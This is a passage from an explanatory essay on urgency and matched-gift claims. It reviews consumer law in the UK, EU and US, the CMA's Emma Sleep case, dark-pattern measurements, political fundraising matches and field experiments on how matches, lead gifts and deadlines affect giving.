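To apply the accounts of manipulation, somebody would have to find out why a fundraiser mentioned a deadline or how carefully a supporter thought before giving. It is much easier to check whether a sale ended on the day the shop said it would. Most consumer regulators therefore accept urgency if the reason for it is real. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in its guidance *Unfair commercial practices* (2025) that it is illegal for a seller to let a countdown clock run out and then restart it with the same offer. The CMA thinks a clock is "unlikely to be problematic" if the offer really ends and no very similar one follows soon afterwards.

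A rule against false claims still lets senders tell people when a real sale ends, which is useful to know. It also means that senders give something up when they set a deadline. A shop that ends its sale on Sunday loses the customers who would have bought at the sale price on Monday, and a charity that closes a real match gives up whatever is left in the fund. A sender who invents a deadline loses nothing until someone notices, so requiring deadlines to be real should make them rarer.

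### What EU, UK and US law prohibit

The EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*, adopted in 2005, has a blacklist of practices that are unfair whatever their effect. Item 7 bans traders from falsely stating that a product, or particular terms for it, will be available only for "a very limited time" in order to get an immediate decision and deny consumers enough time or opportunity to make an informed choice. A true deadline falls outside item 7, however short it is. According to one of its recitals, the directive also does not affect incentives that may legitimately influence consumers.

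The UK has its own blacklist in Schedule 20 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Paragraph 7, in force since 6 April 2025, is almost the same as the EU's item 7 but omits the word "very". A shop that falsely says its offer will last only three weeks could therefore break the UK ban, whereas an EU regulator might have to rely on the directive's general rules against misleading consumers.

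The blacklist is harder to apply to invented shortages, because paragraph 7 is about time, not quantity. Paragraph 20 covers inaccurate information about a product's availability, but only if the trader intends to get people to buy on worse than normal market terms. A shop that charges the usual price but advertises "only three left" when its warehouse is full has probably broken neither paragraph. The CMA would have to use the Act's general ban on misleading actions, which applies if a claim is likely to make the average consumer take a different decision.

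Under the law, the average consumer is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful. But if a trader could foresee that a practice would affect a vulnerable group, the standard is an average member of that group instead. According to *Unfair commercial practices*, people can be vulnerable because of age, health, credulity or circumstances such as mourning.

American law has no such blacklist. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. In its pricing guides, the agency also tells sellers not to make a "limited" offer that isn't limited. An invented deadline should usually count as material, because sellers use deadlines expecting them to affect decisions.

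### The Emma Sleep case

The CMA began investigating the online mattress seller Emma Sleep in November 2022, and the case moved slowly. The agency set out its concerns in July 2023, threatened court action in May 2024 and filed its claim that October (CMA, *Emma Group*, 2022). On 22 May 2026 the High Court approved a settlement in which Emma admitted breaking the law with misleading countdown timers, false "high demand" messages and false discount claims. The company promised not to run "limited time" sales if substantially similar deals continue after the deadline (CMA, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *UK consumer law revolution* (2026) describes the order as drawing a clear line between legitimate promotional pressure and unlawful manipulation.

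The CMA had to ask a court to find that Emma had broken the law, but since April 2025 it has been able to decide such cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. By late May 2026 it had opened 14 investigations under these powers and finished one, into the motoring company the AA, which ended in £4.2 million of fines and £760,000 of refunds. The retailers under investigation include Wayfair, Appliances Direct and Marks Electrical, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Mondaq's *The UK's consumer law revolution starts here* reported that the CMA had also reviewed more than 400 businesses and written to 100 of them about problems such as misleading countdown timers.

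The CMA did less well with the rest of its case against Emma, which concerned prices in the form "was £200, now £100". It asked the High Court to make Emma sell at least one mattress at the higher price for every two it sold at the discount, and in July 2026 the court refused. The judge thought it relevant whether Emma had genuinely believed it could sell many mattresses at the higher price, although Norton Rose Fulbright's *CMA setback in Emma Sleep case as enforcement order refused* notes that the court had no evidence of what Emma had expected. An investigator can catch a false countdown clock without evidence of what the seller believed, by visiting the website again after the clock has run out.

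The judge also rejected Emma's argument that its customers were satisfied with what they bought. That argument resembles the procrastination defence of deadlines, which seemed to justify invented deadlines as long as people were glad afterwards that they had acted. A trader can't use that defence in an English court if the false claim affected the customer's decision.

### Which rules reach charities

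The CMA's guidance says that organisations with charitable aims can count as traders when they ask for donations. But paragraph 7 bans false time limits on a "product", and someone who gives £40 to a hospice usually buys nothing, so it is unclear how a court would treat a matched-gift offer that falsely "ends at midnight". The EU directive raises a similar difficulty because it defines a trader as someone acting for purposes related to a trade, business, craft or profession. A charity that sells Christmas cards with a fake countdown clock clearly meets that definition, but one that only asks for money may not.

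In the UK, the Fundraising Regulator's Code of Fundraising Practice fills much of this gap. It forbids charities to mislead donors, so an invented match or deadline breaks the code. It also bans undue pressure, which a true deadline could create. The regulator can investigate complaints and publish its findings, but it can't fine a charity.

The FTC Act covers companies that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, which leaves out most genuine charities. The FTC can still sue a sham charity that enriches the people who run it. The agency's Telemarketing Sales Rule also bans for-profit callers from making false or misleading statements to get charitable gifts. Otherwise, enforcement falls mainly to the states. Most have charitable solicitation laws, which their attorneys general enforce and which generally prohibit misleading statements to donors. Such a law can cover a false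 promise to double every gift even if the law doesn't mention matching gifts.

Free-speech law also gives American states a reason to target false claims. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's limits on professional fundraisers' fees. In *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), it let Illinois sue fundraisers for allegedly deceiving donors about how much of their money would reach a veterans' charity. A ban on false deadlines in charity appeals would be much easier to defend than a ban on true ones, which would probably face a serious constitutional challenge.

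### Which rules reach political committees

State charity laws usually exclude political committees, and the FTC Act generally doesn't cover their appeals. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, does not oversee the matching offers that groups send by text, according to WBUR (2024). States may have some power under their ordinary consumer laws. In *WinRed v. Ellison* (2023), a federal appeals court held that federal election law did not stop Minnesota's attorney general from investigating the Republican donation platform WinRed. In *Arkansans Should be Wary of Deceptive Texts and Emails*, Arkansas Attorney General Tim Griffin accused politicians, parties and committees of "preying on our people" with false promises to match gifts, but a warning to donors doesn't penalise anyone.

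Federal fraud law applies to political committees. In a 2021 case against a group called KAGC, prosecutors cited its promise of "5X" matching. Kappel, a lawyer quoted in Axios' *DOJ signals scrutiny of popular fundraising gimmick*, thought this put every fundraiser who used the pitch on notice. But the case is weak evidence that an ordinary campaign would face charges, because the group's fraud extended to almost everything it did. Paul S. Ryan of the watchdog Common Cause told Mother Jones (*The Justice Department Considers the Trump Campaign’s Favorite Fundraising Tactic a Scam*, 2021) that he wouldn't guess whether prosecutors would pursue a committee that spent its money properly but lied about a match.

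The most specific rules on political matches come from ActBlue, a company that processes most Democratic online donations. In August 2025 it announced a ban on unverified matching claims (ActBlue). ActBlue's *Matching Program Standards* requires an organisation to be ready to document its match, and a "200% match" must add two dollars for each dollar given. The company also considers it misleading to use one small donor's $25 to "match" $25 from another (ActBlue, *Our Progress on Account Use Policy Enforcement*). A committee that does this is only moving money it already had. Documentation of a match can prove that the matching donor paid, but not that the donor would otherwise have kept the money.

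### How common false claims are

The best count of false urgency in online shops comes from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019). Dark patterns are designs that benefit a service by steering people towards choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers used software to pick out the English-language shops from a list of 361,102 popular websites. A program then visited product pages, put items in the basket and tried to check out. It collected text from about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 sites. Other software grouped similar messages, and the researchers searched the groups by hand.

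The researchers found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those they checked. To test the countdown timers, they had a program return every four hours for five days. They called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer or if the offer was still available after the timer ran out.

| Message | Number found | Number shown to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 on 361 sites | 157 on 140 sites |
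| Low stock | 632 on 581 sites | 17 on 17 sites |
| Limited time, with no end date | 88 on 84 sites | No figure |
| High demand | 47 on 43 sites | No figure, but 38 appeared whatever the product |

About 40% of the timers were therefore false, and the real share may well be higher. Five days is too short to expose a false ten-day countdown, and a shop that replaced one sale with a similar one could also pass the test. The count of 17 false stock messages is even less complete. Mathur and colleagues excluded sites whose stock numbers stayed the same between visits, so a shop that always claimed to have three left would not have been counted. They also left out anything the text alone couldn't reveal, such as misleading colours and layouts, and the list of sites dates from 2018.

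Of the 17 shops with false stock messages, 16 lowered the number on a fixed schedule and one picked it at random. Eight got their numbers from other companies' software, including the Shopify add-ons Hurrify and Booster. Years before chatbots could write such messages, a small shop could use this software to add false scarcity claims to every page without writing any text itself.

The researchers' definition is stricter than the regulators' rule. They count every countdown timer as a dark pattern, even a true one, because timers make people feel more hurried and some people don't notice the effect. Someone who objects only to false claims would not object to the 236 timers that weren't found to be false, unless a longer test showed that some of them were.

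A later study led by Mathur, *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), examined more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 US election cycle. It measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three were directly deceptive, such as altering the sender field to make a message look like part of an existing conversation, and the median active sender used these 5% of the time. The other three, which included sensational clickbait, appeared 37% of the time. By collecting emails in different parts of the country, the researchers also showed that senders were testing versions of their emails against each other.

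According to Brookings' *The First Amendment can help stop dark patterns in campaign fundraising*, urgency was one of the six tactics, but neither percentage measures how often deadlines or matches were false. The study mentions misleading match claims only as something people may encounter after opening an email. It shows that pressure is routine in political email and that outright deception is less common, at least in what readers see before they open a message.

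### Inflated matches and older donors

Political matches have grown well beyond the doubling that charities usually offer. In 2024 WBUR found text messages from both parties that promised six or seven times a donor's gift. A candidate's own campaign would find such an offer hard to honour, because federal law let one person give a candidate only $3,300 per election in the 2023–24 cycle. At a ratio of 7:1, a matching donor who gave the full amount would cover only about $471 of small gifts. Some political groups can accept unlimited sums, so they could fund matches this large.

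Axios reported that, by all indications, little or no matching took place even among legitimate political groups. In a newsletter post, Samuels thought it extremely likely that any campaign's matching pledge was a lie. Neither gives a count, but the response to ActBlue's rule offers some support. In the two weeks after the November 2025 elections, ActBlue saw 92% fewer new donation forms with matches than the average for earlier cycles, although committees with real matching donors could have submitted their documents and continued to offer matches.

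The comparison is imperfect because 2025 had fewer major races than most election years, and some committees may have dropped real matches to avoid the paperwork. ActBlue also has an interest in showing that its rule works. In the same month, Sludge's *The Democrats Won't Stop Spamming* (2025) reported that enforcement seemed lax, though a source at ActBlue said the company had acted against dozens of groups. Sludge also cited the Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica, who found that one network of committees had given Democratic campaigns only 1.6% of the money it raised. A donor to that network would have had little effect on an election even if every match had been real.

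Bonica thinks the crudeness of these appeals serves to filter out sceptical readers. In *Spam PACs Raise Money by Deceiving Seniors*, published in his newsletter data4democracy, he compares fake deadlines and "phantom matches" to the obvious warning signs in fraudsters' emails. The readers who remain, many of them elderly, are those most likely to respond to further pressure. If he is right, a test based on how a reasonable consumer would react would miss much of the harm, and the British test for vulnerable groups would suit the problem better.

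Samuels reports that nearly 20,000 people each gave more than 100 times through ActBlue in the 2023–24 cycle, and that one person in Washington state made over 33,000 donations. These figures are alarming, but they don't show how old the donors were or which messages prompted them to give. A donor can also divide one payment among many candidates, which inflates the count. The figures are better evidence that some people give compulsively than that false claims of matched gifts caused them to.

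### True claims that mislead

Regulators also object to some claims that are literally true. In an open letter to businesses, the CMA warned that a claim can be deceptive "even if the words used are literally true", and its *Urgency claims and price reduction claims* gives examples. In one, a shop takes 50% off a product from 1 to 7 May. The offer ends on time, but from 8 to 14 May the shop takes 50% off everything, including that product. Another shop truthfully reports that ten people are looking at an item, but has plenty in stock. A third truthfully says it sold 100 units in 24 hours, but those sales were a month ago.

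In each example the customer wrongly comes to believe that they would lose the item or the discount by waiting. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, applies the same idea to hotels. A booking site may not say that five rooms are left if that number isn't for the dates the customer searched. The most defensible version of this view therefore prohibits false impressions as well as false words. It would not allow a charity to close its match at midnight on 31 December with a second one ready to open on 3 January.

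This wider rule also limits senders' ability to create scarcity by dividing up an offer. A seller can make "only five left" true by putting out five items at a time, and a charity can split a £50,000 match into five funds of £10,000, each always about to run out. The CMA's examples treat a low-stock claim as misleading if new stock will arrive shortly, and by the same reasoning the divided match would be misleading too. It is less clear how long a sender must wait before repeating an offer. One CMA example treats ten days as too soon for a game to bring back a costume it had sold for "only" five days. The guidance sets no general waiting period, and many charities run a match every December.

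A deadline that the sender invents and then keeps is the hardest case for this view. In 2017 Roll Call described an email from a candidate named Hamadanchy, whose campaign said "a group of supporters" would match gifts if 50 people donated by midnight on Thursday. On Friday the campaign announced it had "unlocked" the match. Senator Joe Donnelly's campaign asked for 500 donors by 30 September. Each campaign chose its own threshold. If Hamadanchy's supporters were real and would have withheld their money had only 49 people given, everything his campaign said would be true, even though the target existed only to hurry people.

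Donnelly's date at least mattered outside the email, because 30 September is the end of a reporting quarter, after which campaigns disclose how much they have raised, and a strong total can attract other donors. The email breaks the wider rule if it passes the date off as a sign of financial need, but not if it says plainly that the quarter is ending and the campaign wants a good total.

Someone who draws the line at false claims can accept this result, since nothing about the pressure is hidden. If regulators had to judge why a campaign chose Thursday, they would face the same problem as the High Court in the Emma case, where the outcome depended partly on what a company had believed. A charity could also remove most of the remaining doubt by saying, "We chose this date to encourage people to give before Christmas."

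However, a rule against false claims would not have stopped any of the honest appeals that Olive Cooke received. British regulators already have other rules against pressure. Paragraph 28 of Schedule 20 bans persistent and unwanted solicitations, and the fundraising code bans undue pressure. Both apply even when an appeal contains nothing false. Even the Emma order covers more than accuracy. According to the summary on Mondaq, the company's information must be free of design elements that create "unwarranted urgency", which could include a large red clock above an offer that really does end tonight.

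## Do matches raise giving, and do they add money?

Economists have tested matched gifts by sending different versions of an appeal to randomly chosen donors. In most of these experiments, donors gave somewhat more when offered a match than when the letter mentioned no large gift. But offering a match raised little or no more than announcing a large gift with no conditions attached. A charity that promises donations will be "doubled", instead of plainly announcing the same £50,000 gift, therefore has little basis for arguing that its beneficiaries need the extra money the promise brings in.

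### Bigger ratios, much the same gifts

In August 2005, Karlan and List worked with a liberal American civil liberties group that was writing to 50,083 past donors about Supreme Court nominations. A third received the ordinary letter. The rest received the same letter with an extra paragraph in which a "concerned fellow member" offered to match gifts at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1. The matching donors were anonymous but real, and had agreed to pay only if others gave. The table shows the gifts received over the next month.

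| Offer | Share who gave | Donors' own gifts, per letter sent | Charity's total, per letter sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 1:1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| 2:1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| 3:1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Across the three match groups, people gave 19% more of their own money than the control group did, because about four more people in every thousand gave. Higher ratios in this experiment increased the charity's total almost entirely because the matching donors paid more, although the fundraising writer Kent Dove had claimed that a 2:1 offer "greatly adds to the match's attractiveness".

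These figures are imprecise because only about 300 people in the control group gave, and about 230 in the 1:1 group. Going by Karlan and List's standard errors, the 1:1 offer could have changed donors' own giving by anything from −11% to +42%. Similarly, a 3:1 offer could have led donors to give up to a quarter more or a quarter less than a 1:1 offer. But Epperson and Reif describe a similar result from Kesternich and colleagues, who tested matches on German bus company customers who could pay to offset the carbon emissions from their trips. More of them paid when offered a 1:1 match, and a 3:1 match did no better. None of the experiments that Epperson and Reif review tested a match above 3:1, so there is no direct evidence from them on the sixfold and sevenfold matches in American political texts.

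In *Small matches and charitable giving* (2011), Karlan, List and Shafir found weaker effects. They sent two mailings to nearly 20,000 past donors to a charity, offering to add either a dollar or about 33 cents for each dollar given. In the full sample, giving rose only after the match deadline had passed. The match itself probably didn't cause the increase, since donors attracted by it would have given before the deadline. The letters may have worked as reminders, or the increase may be due to chance. According to Epperson and Reif, it loses statistical significance in an analysis that uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few large gifts.

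Karlan and colleagues also found that active donors tended to respond well to the match, while lapsed donors ignored it or gave less. But in an earlier experiment by Eckel and Grossman, which Epperson and Reif also cover, continuing members became less likely to give. Charities therefore can't yet use this research to decide which supporters should get the match letter.

The evidence is better for poorer donors. In *Charitable Giving by the Poor*, Adena, Hakimov and Huck (2024) predicted, in advance and on record, that a match would lead poor people to give more of their own money, because they would be more sensitive to price than rich people. A microlending company in Kyrgyzstan then asked over 180,000 of its clients to donate to social projects, and the prediction held. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary on Huck's website, reports a 37% increase in giving.

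### Announcing the gift instead

Readers also learn from a match offer that a major donor thinks well of the charity. To separate the effect of this endorsement from that of the lower price of giving, an experimenter needs a group who hear about the large gift but get no match. Fundraisers call a large gift announced this way a lead gift or a challenge gift.

Huck and Rasul (2010) made this comparison in *Matched Fundraising*, working with the Bavarian State Opera in June 2006. The opera wrote to recent ticket buyers, asking them to support music workshops for disadvantaged children. Four versions of the letter went to 14,000 people.

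| What the opera told the reader | Average gift | Average received per gift, with match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a large gift | €74 | €74 |
| A donor is giving €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| The donor will add 50 cents per euro, up to €60,000 | €101 | €151 |
| The donor will add a euro per euro, up to €60,000 | €92 | €185 |

Announcing the lead gift without a match raised the average donation by 78%. Using the gift as a 1:1 match instead lowered that average by 30%. About 4.2% of people gave when offered the match, against 3.5% when told only about the gift, but that difference could be chance. For each letter sent, people gave about €4.60 when told only about the gift and about €3.90 when offered the match. If Huck and Rasul had compared the match only with the plain letter, they would have concluded that matching makes donors more generous. Karlan and List had no lead-gift group, so the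 endorsement may account for some or all of the 19% increase they found.

Epperson and Reif discuss three field studies that compared a match with a lead gift. In two of them, the lead gift raised more from donors, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the third, by Adena and Huck, the match attracted more donors who gave smaller amounts and raised slightly more per letter. The safest reading is that a lead gift raises about as much from other donors as a match does.

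Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2015), in *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes*, fitted a model of donors' choices to the opera data and concluded that a charity does best by just announcing the lead gift. That is a prediction from one campaign, and Epperson and Reif point out that the model overestimates giving under one scheme the opera tried, in which the lead donor added €20 to any gift, however small. More people gave under that scheme than with the lead gift alone, but the average gift fell by almost half.

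In *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, Rondeau and List (2008) reported that challenge gifts raised giving but matches didn't. In 2004 the British Columbia chapter of the Sierra Club of Canada asked 3,000 supporters to help it teach 200 more children about the environment. It divided them into four groups of 750 and promised refunds if a group's appeal missed its target.

- Supporters who heard only that the programme needed $5,000 gave $1,375, from 30 donors.
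- Supporters who heard that $2,500 of this was already promised as "start-up money" gave $1,620, from 37 donors.
- Supporters who heard that a donor would match the first $2,500 gave $1,235, from 36 donors.
- Supporters who heard only that the programme needed $2,500 gave $945, from 34 donors.

These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. The challenge gift drew only seven more donors than the $5,000 appeal, and its lead over the match could also be chance. The refund rule also made the challenge gift and the match equivalent. If supporters gave $2,500, the whole lead gift went to the programme under either letter, and if they didn't, everyone got their money back. Rondeau and List were in effect comparing two descriptions of one offer, and describing it as "double the impact" raised no more than describing it as "start-up money". The result may help someone choose between those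 phrases, but it isn't evidence about how donors respond to price.

### What an elasticity of −1 means

When the price elasticity of giving is −1, donors spend the same with a match as without one, as in the earlier example of the £40 gift. To see why, write R for the amount the charity receives, p for the price of giving and S for what donors spend. Since p is the amount spent per pound received,

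S = p × R.

For small changes, the percentage change in S is the percentage change in p plus the percentage change in R. If the price falls by 1% and the elasticity is −1, the charity receives 1% more, so the two changes cancel and donors spend the same amount as before. At −0.5, the charity receives only 0.5% more, so donors spend 0.5% less. At −1.5, the charity receives 1.5% more, so donors spend 0.5% more. Economists call a fall in donors' own spending crowding out and a rise crowding in.

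A 1:1 match halves the price, which is too big a change for adding percentages, so the calculation needs logarithms. In Karlan and List's experiment, the total per letter rose from $0.813 to $1.874 as the price fell from $1.00 to $0.50:

ln(1.874 / 0.813) ÷ ln(0.50 / 1.00) = 0.835 ÷ −0.693 ≈ −1.20

That is slightly more negative than −1, because donors' own gifts rose by 15%. For the opera, using the average amount received per gift, the 1:1 match has an elasticity of about −1.3 compared with the plain letter, but only about −0.5 compared with the letter announcing the lead gift. So when people already knew about the €60,000 lead gift, the lower price led them to give less of their own money.

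Karlan and List themselves report an elasticity of −0.30, which looks much weaker than −1.20, but they were measuring donors' own gifts, which rose by 19% while the average price fell by 64%. On that measure, an elasticity of 0 means donors' spending stays the same. Huck and Rasul complain that mixing up the two measures has caused confusion in the literature.

### The Osaka meta-analysis

*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. In the July 2026 revision, the average price elasticity of the total the charity receives is −1.75. It is −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for rebates, which return part of the gift to the donor.

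The elasticity of −2.44 is weaker support for matches than it looks next to −1.20 or −0.5, because much of the difference comes from how it was calculated. When a paper didn't report an elasticity, Clochard and colleagues usually calculated one from simple percentages. Suppose a charity offers a 1:1 match and nobody changes their own gift. The total rises by 100% and the price of giving falls by 50%, so simple percentages give an elasticity of −2, while the logarithmic formula gives −1. By simple percentages, Karlan and List's 1:1 result becomes −2.6 and their 3:1 result −4.8, although donors' own gifts were almost identical in the two groups. The meta-analysis mixes these calculations with elasticities that other researchers estimated in their own ways, so no single value in it corresponds to donors' own gifts staying the same.

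The estimates for donors' own gifts are easier to interpret, because 0 means no change under either formula. The average is −0.50, which implies that halving the price leads people to give about 25% more of their own money. After a correction for publication bias, it is −0.29, or about 14% more, close to Karlan and List's 15%. These averages include rebates, with the gift counted before the refund, but matches and rebates did not differ significantly on this measure.

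That correction is needed because the least precise studies tended to report the strongest elasticities, as one would expect if researchers or journals had left weak results from small studies unpublished. The same correction moves the elasticity of the charity's total from −1.75 to −1.12. Small studies can also differ from large ones for other reasons, so the corrected figure is uncertain. Clochard and colleagues could not reliably test whether researchers had chosen their analyses to get significant results. Results also vary widely across studies, and a new study could plausibly find an elasticity anywhere from −4.3 to +0.8.

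Twelve of the 28 studies in these papers took place in laboratories, and in more than half of the 28, participants gave away money that the researchers had just handed them. These conditions are very different from those of a fundraising letter. When Rondeau and List ran a version of their experiment with students, nearly all contributed, compared with fewer than 5% of the Sierra Club's supporters. However, Clochard and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall price elasticity of giving between studies inside and outside the laboratory. The gap between matches and rebates does narrow outside the laboratory, perhaps because people in laboratories read the instructions more carefully, or because experienced donors realise that the two schemes can amount to the same thing.

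This gap matters more to the dispute about matches than the averages do. If a donor gives $50 with a 1:1 match, the donor spends $50 and the charity receives $100. The same is true if a donor gives $100 and gets $50 back. Anyone who cared only about the price would treat the two offers alike. In the experiments, people chose roughly the same initial gift under both, and the match then added to it. Many donors seem to settle on an amount without much regard for how much the charity receives.

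*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2023), a broader review of fundraising methods, lists four with the most robust support: focusing on individual beneficiaries, making donations visible to others, describing what a gift achieves, and tax deductibility. Matching isn't on the list, but that shouldn't count heavily against it because the review did not calculate an average effect for matches.

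### More donors or larger gifts?

A match can bring in more donors than a plain appeal, but the evidence is uneven. Karlan and List found a clear increase when they pooled their three match ratios, and the bus company experiment also showed one at 1:1. The opera study and the one by Karlan and colleagues showed no significant change overall. Epperson and Reif could not identify a general pattern.

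There is little evidence that matches make individual gifts larger. In Karlan and List's experiment, the average gift was $45.54 without a match and $43.87 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with announcing a lead gift alone, offering a match lowered the average gift by roughly a quarter in Adena and Huck's experiment and a third in the opera experiment. The average can fall without anyone giving less, because a match may attract new donors who give small amounts. But the opera's match attracted so few extra donors that many people must have given less than they would have if they had heard only about the lead gift.

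### Gifts from other months and other charities

Karlan and List counted gifts for one month, but the civil liberties group wrote to its donors eight to ten times a year. If someone gave in August because of the match and then ignored the October letter, the experiment recorded a gain that the group didn't keep.

Epperson and Reif found only a few studies that followed donors for longer, and the results conflict. Meier offered students a match if they gave to two funds when paying their university fees. More of them gave to both while the match lasted, but after it ended they gave less than the control group, and this drop cancelled the earlier gain. In the bus company experiment, customers who had seen the 1:1 match went on paying for offsets more often after it ended, but those who had seen the 3:1 match did not. In the experiment by Karlan and colleagues, the increase came after the deadline.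 A match may bring forward gifts that donors would have made later, or it may start a habit of giving, and nobody can yet predict which.

There is even less evidence on whether matches take money from other charities. Meer studied daily donations on a website where people fund school projects, and found that projects received slightly more when more of their competitors had matches. That is reassuring, but visitors to the site have already come to give to schools, and a household choosing between a hospice and a food bank in December may behave differently.

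### Whether the matching donor adds money

The last question is whether the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money. It has the least evidence, although far more money depends on it than on the other three. In Karlan and List's experiment, the people offered a match gave $32,294, about $5,100 more than the same number of people would have given at the control group's rate. At the advertised ratios, the matching donors owed about $64,600 on those gifts. The match therefore added almost $70,000 if the matching donors would otherwise have kept their money, but only about $5,100 if they would have given it anyway, or less if some of that $5,100 replaced later gifts.

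More than 90% of the possible gain therefore depends on what the matching donors would have done without a match. Karlan and List randomised only the letters, so their experiment didn't test this. The conditional agreement let the matching donors hold back money that nobody matched, but that doesn't show they would have given the group nothing that year without a match.

Across all 25,000 letters in the opera's wider campaign, people gave more than €120,000, which used up the lead donor's €60,000. So the opera received from that donor exactly what it had announced as an outright gift in one version of the letter. If donations had been too low to use up the €60,000, it is hard to see how both that letter and the match letters could have been true.

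A direct test would randomly ask some major donors for an outright gift and others for a match pledge, then compare what each group gave over the next few years. Few charities have enough major donors to get a precise answer. The reviews by Epperson and Reif and by Clochard and colleagues cover only how people respond to match offers. The evidence on matching donors is still mostly anecdotes like those in the comments on GiveWell's posts.

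### What this means for the incentive and manipulation views

The argument that a match is an honest price cut depends on donors noticing what their money buys. Some do, such as the poorer donors in Kyrgyzstan, who behaved as the argument predicted. The opera-goers who gave less when a match supplied part of the money were also acting sensibly, like a supporter who sends £20 so that the charity will receive £40. But the price argument doesn't easily explain why the civil liberties donors gave about the same at 1:1 and 3:1, or why people treat equivalent matches and rebates differently. The idea that a large gift works as an endorsement fits these results better, and a large gift can be an endorsement without being offered as a match.

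The same indifference to ratios fits more than one explanation. Critics who regard matches as manipulation can cite it, because a 3:1 offer should do no better than 1:1 if people respond to the word "matched" without thinking about what it means. But donors who value the endorsement, or who care mainly about their own contribution, would behave the same way. Counts of gifts also don't measure what people believed would happen to the match money, so we can't use them to work out how many had a false belief. The small effects are evidence against the idea that matches are overpowering. In the largest of the American experiments, about 98% of the people offered a match gave nothing. That doesn't answer Noggle or Klenk, whose objections concern what the fundraiser was trying to do and would apply even if the letter persuaded nobody.

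The experiments are most useful for judging illusory matches. A charity that already has its £50,000 can announce the gift and expect to raise about as much from other donors as it would by promising to double their gifts. It therefore can't defend the misleading promise by saying that its patients need it. The hospice is also unlikely to gain anything if a language model rewrites such a gift as a match. But when a donor really will withhold the money unless others give, Huck and Rasul conclude that the charity should accept the match, at the highest ratio it can get, because refusing would mean losing the lead gift altogether.

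## Do deadlines and scarcity change what people do?

In experiments, charities that set shorter deadlines have not clearly gained more donors. Reminders have worked better, although they also lead people to unsubscribe from mailing lists. Scarcity messages make shoppers say they are more likely to buy, but online offers with a time limit often do worse than the same offers without one.

### Three days, ten days or a month

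In 2013, Damgaard and Gravert tested deadlines with DanChurchAid, the Danish charity mentioned earlier. The published version of their paper (2017) covers about 53,000 past donors. Each received an email or a text message with a randomly chosen deadline. Their match, described earlier, made these deadlines real. Email recipients saw the deadline only after opening the message, because the subject line didn't mention it. The 2014 working paper gives these numbers:

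| Message and deadline | People contacted | Donors | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, 3 days | 8,732 | 31 | 0.36% |
| Email, 10 days | 8,704 | 30 | 0.34% |
| Email, 34 days | 2,900 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Text, midnight the next day | 14,871 | 583 | 3.9% |
| Text, 3 days | 14,882 | 583 | 3.9% |
| Text, 34 days | 3,302 | 115 | 3.5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The emails drew too few donors for us to conclude much. In the text messages, which are more informative, the two short deadlines could have brought in anywhere from 7% fewer donors to 32% more than the 34-day deadline. The short deadlines may therefore have had a modest benefit, but not the fourfold one in the earlier example of the procrastinating supporter.

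Most people who gave did so within two or three days, whatever the deadline. That doesn't fit the example either, since the donor in it puts off giving until the last day. When people had 34 days to answer a text, only 11% of gifts came after the third day, and none came in the final two weeks. Damgaard and Gravert call this a "now or never" effect. Damgaard offers two explanations in *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*, a news release from Aarhus BSS at her university. Donors may know they will forget if they wait, or they may give quickly so that nobody asks them again.

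The release's title refers to another result, that donors gave larger amounts when they had longer to decide. Damgaard suggests that people who feel pressed agree quickly but give less. The evidence for larger gifts is thin, because every text donor gave 25 kroner and only nine people gave under the 34-day email deadline. The working paper reports an average gift of 417 kroner for those nine, against 169 and 182 kroner under the shorter deadlines. But it also reports that they gave 1,650 kroner in total, which would make their average only 183 kroner, about the same as under the shorter deadlines.

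### What a reminder gains and costs

Another 8,721 people, whom the 2017 figure of 53,000 appears to leave out, got the email with the ten-day deadline and, unless they had already given, a reminder three days before the deadline. Damgaard and Gravert counted 46 donors in this group, about half again as many as the 30 among people who had the same deadline but no reminder. A second burst of gifts followed the reminder. The result is not secure, because chance alone would produce a gain this large about 4% of the time by their one-sided test, and a difference this large in either direction about 8% of the time.

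The reminder also raised the share of people who unsubscribed by 1.6 percentage points, or 75%. That means about 140 extra people unsubscribed for 16 extra donors, though the charity probably lost little money as a result. It asked for donations three or four times a year, and about one email in 300 produced a gift. At that rate, the 140 people would together have made about two gifts a year if they had stayed. Their leaving matters more as evidence of how people felt about a second request.

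Short deadlines had a similar drawback in the text messages. About 1.5% of people unsubscribed when they had 34 days to give, compared with about 3% when they had three days or less. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, which makes it the clearest effect of deadlines in the experiment. Among email recipients, the length of the deadline made no significant difference to unsubscribing.

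Damgaard and Gravert can't say why the reminder worked. Some people may have forgotten the first email and welcomed the second. Others may not have planned to give until a second message convinced them that the cause was important. Everyone who got a reminder also had a deadline, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reminder alone would have worked as well.

### Why a month did worse than no deadline

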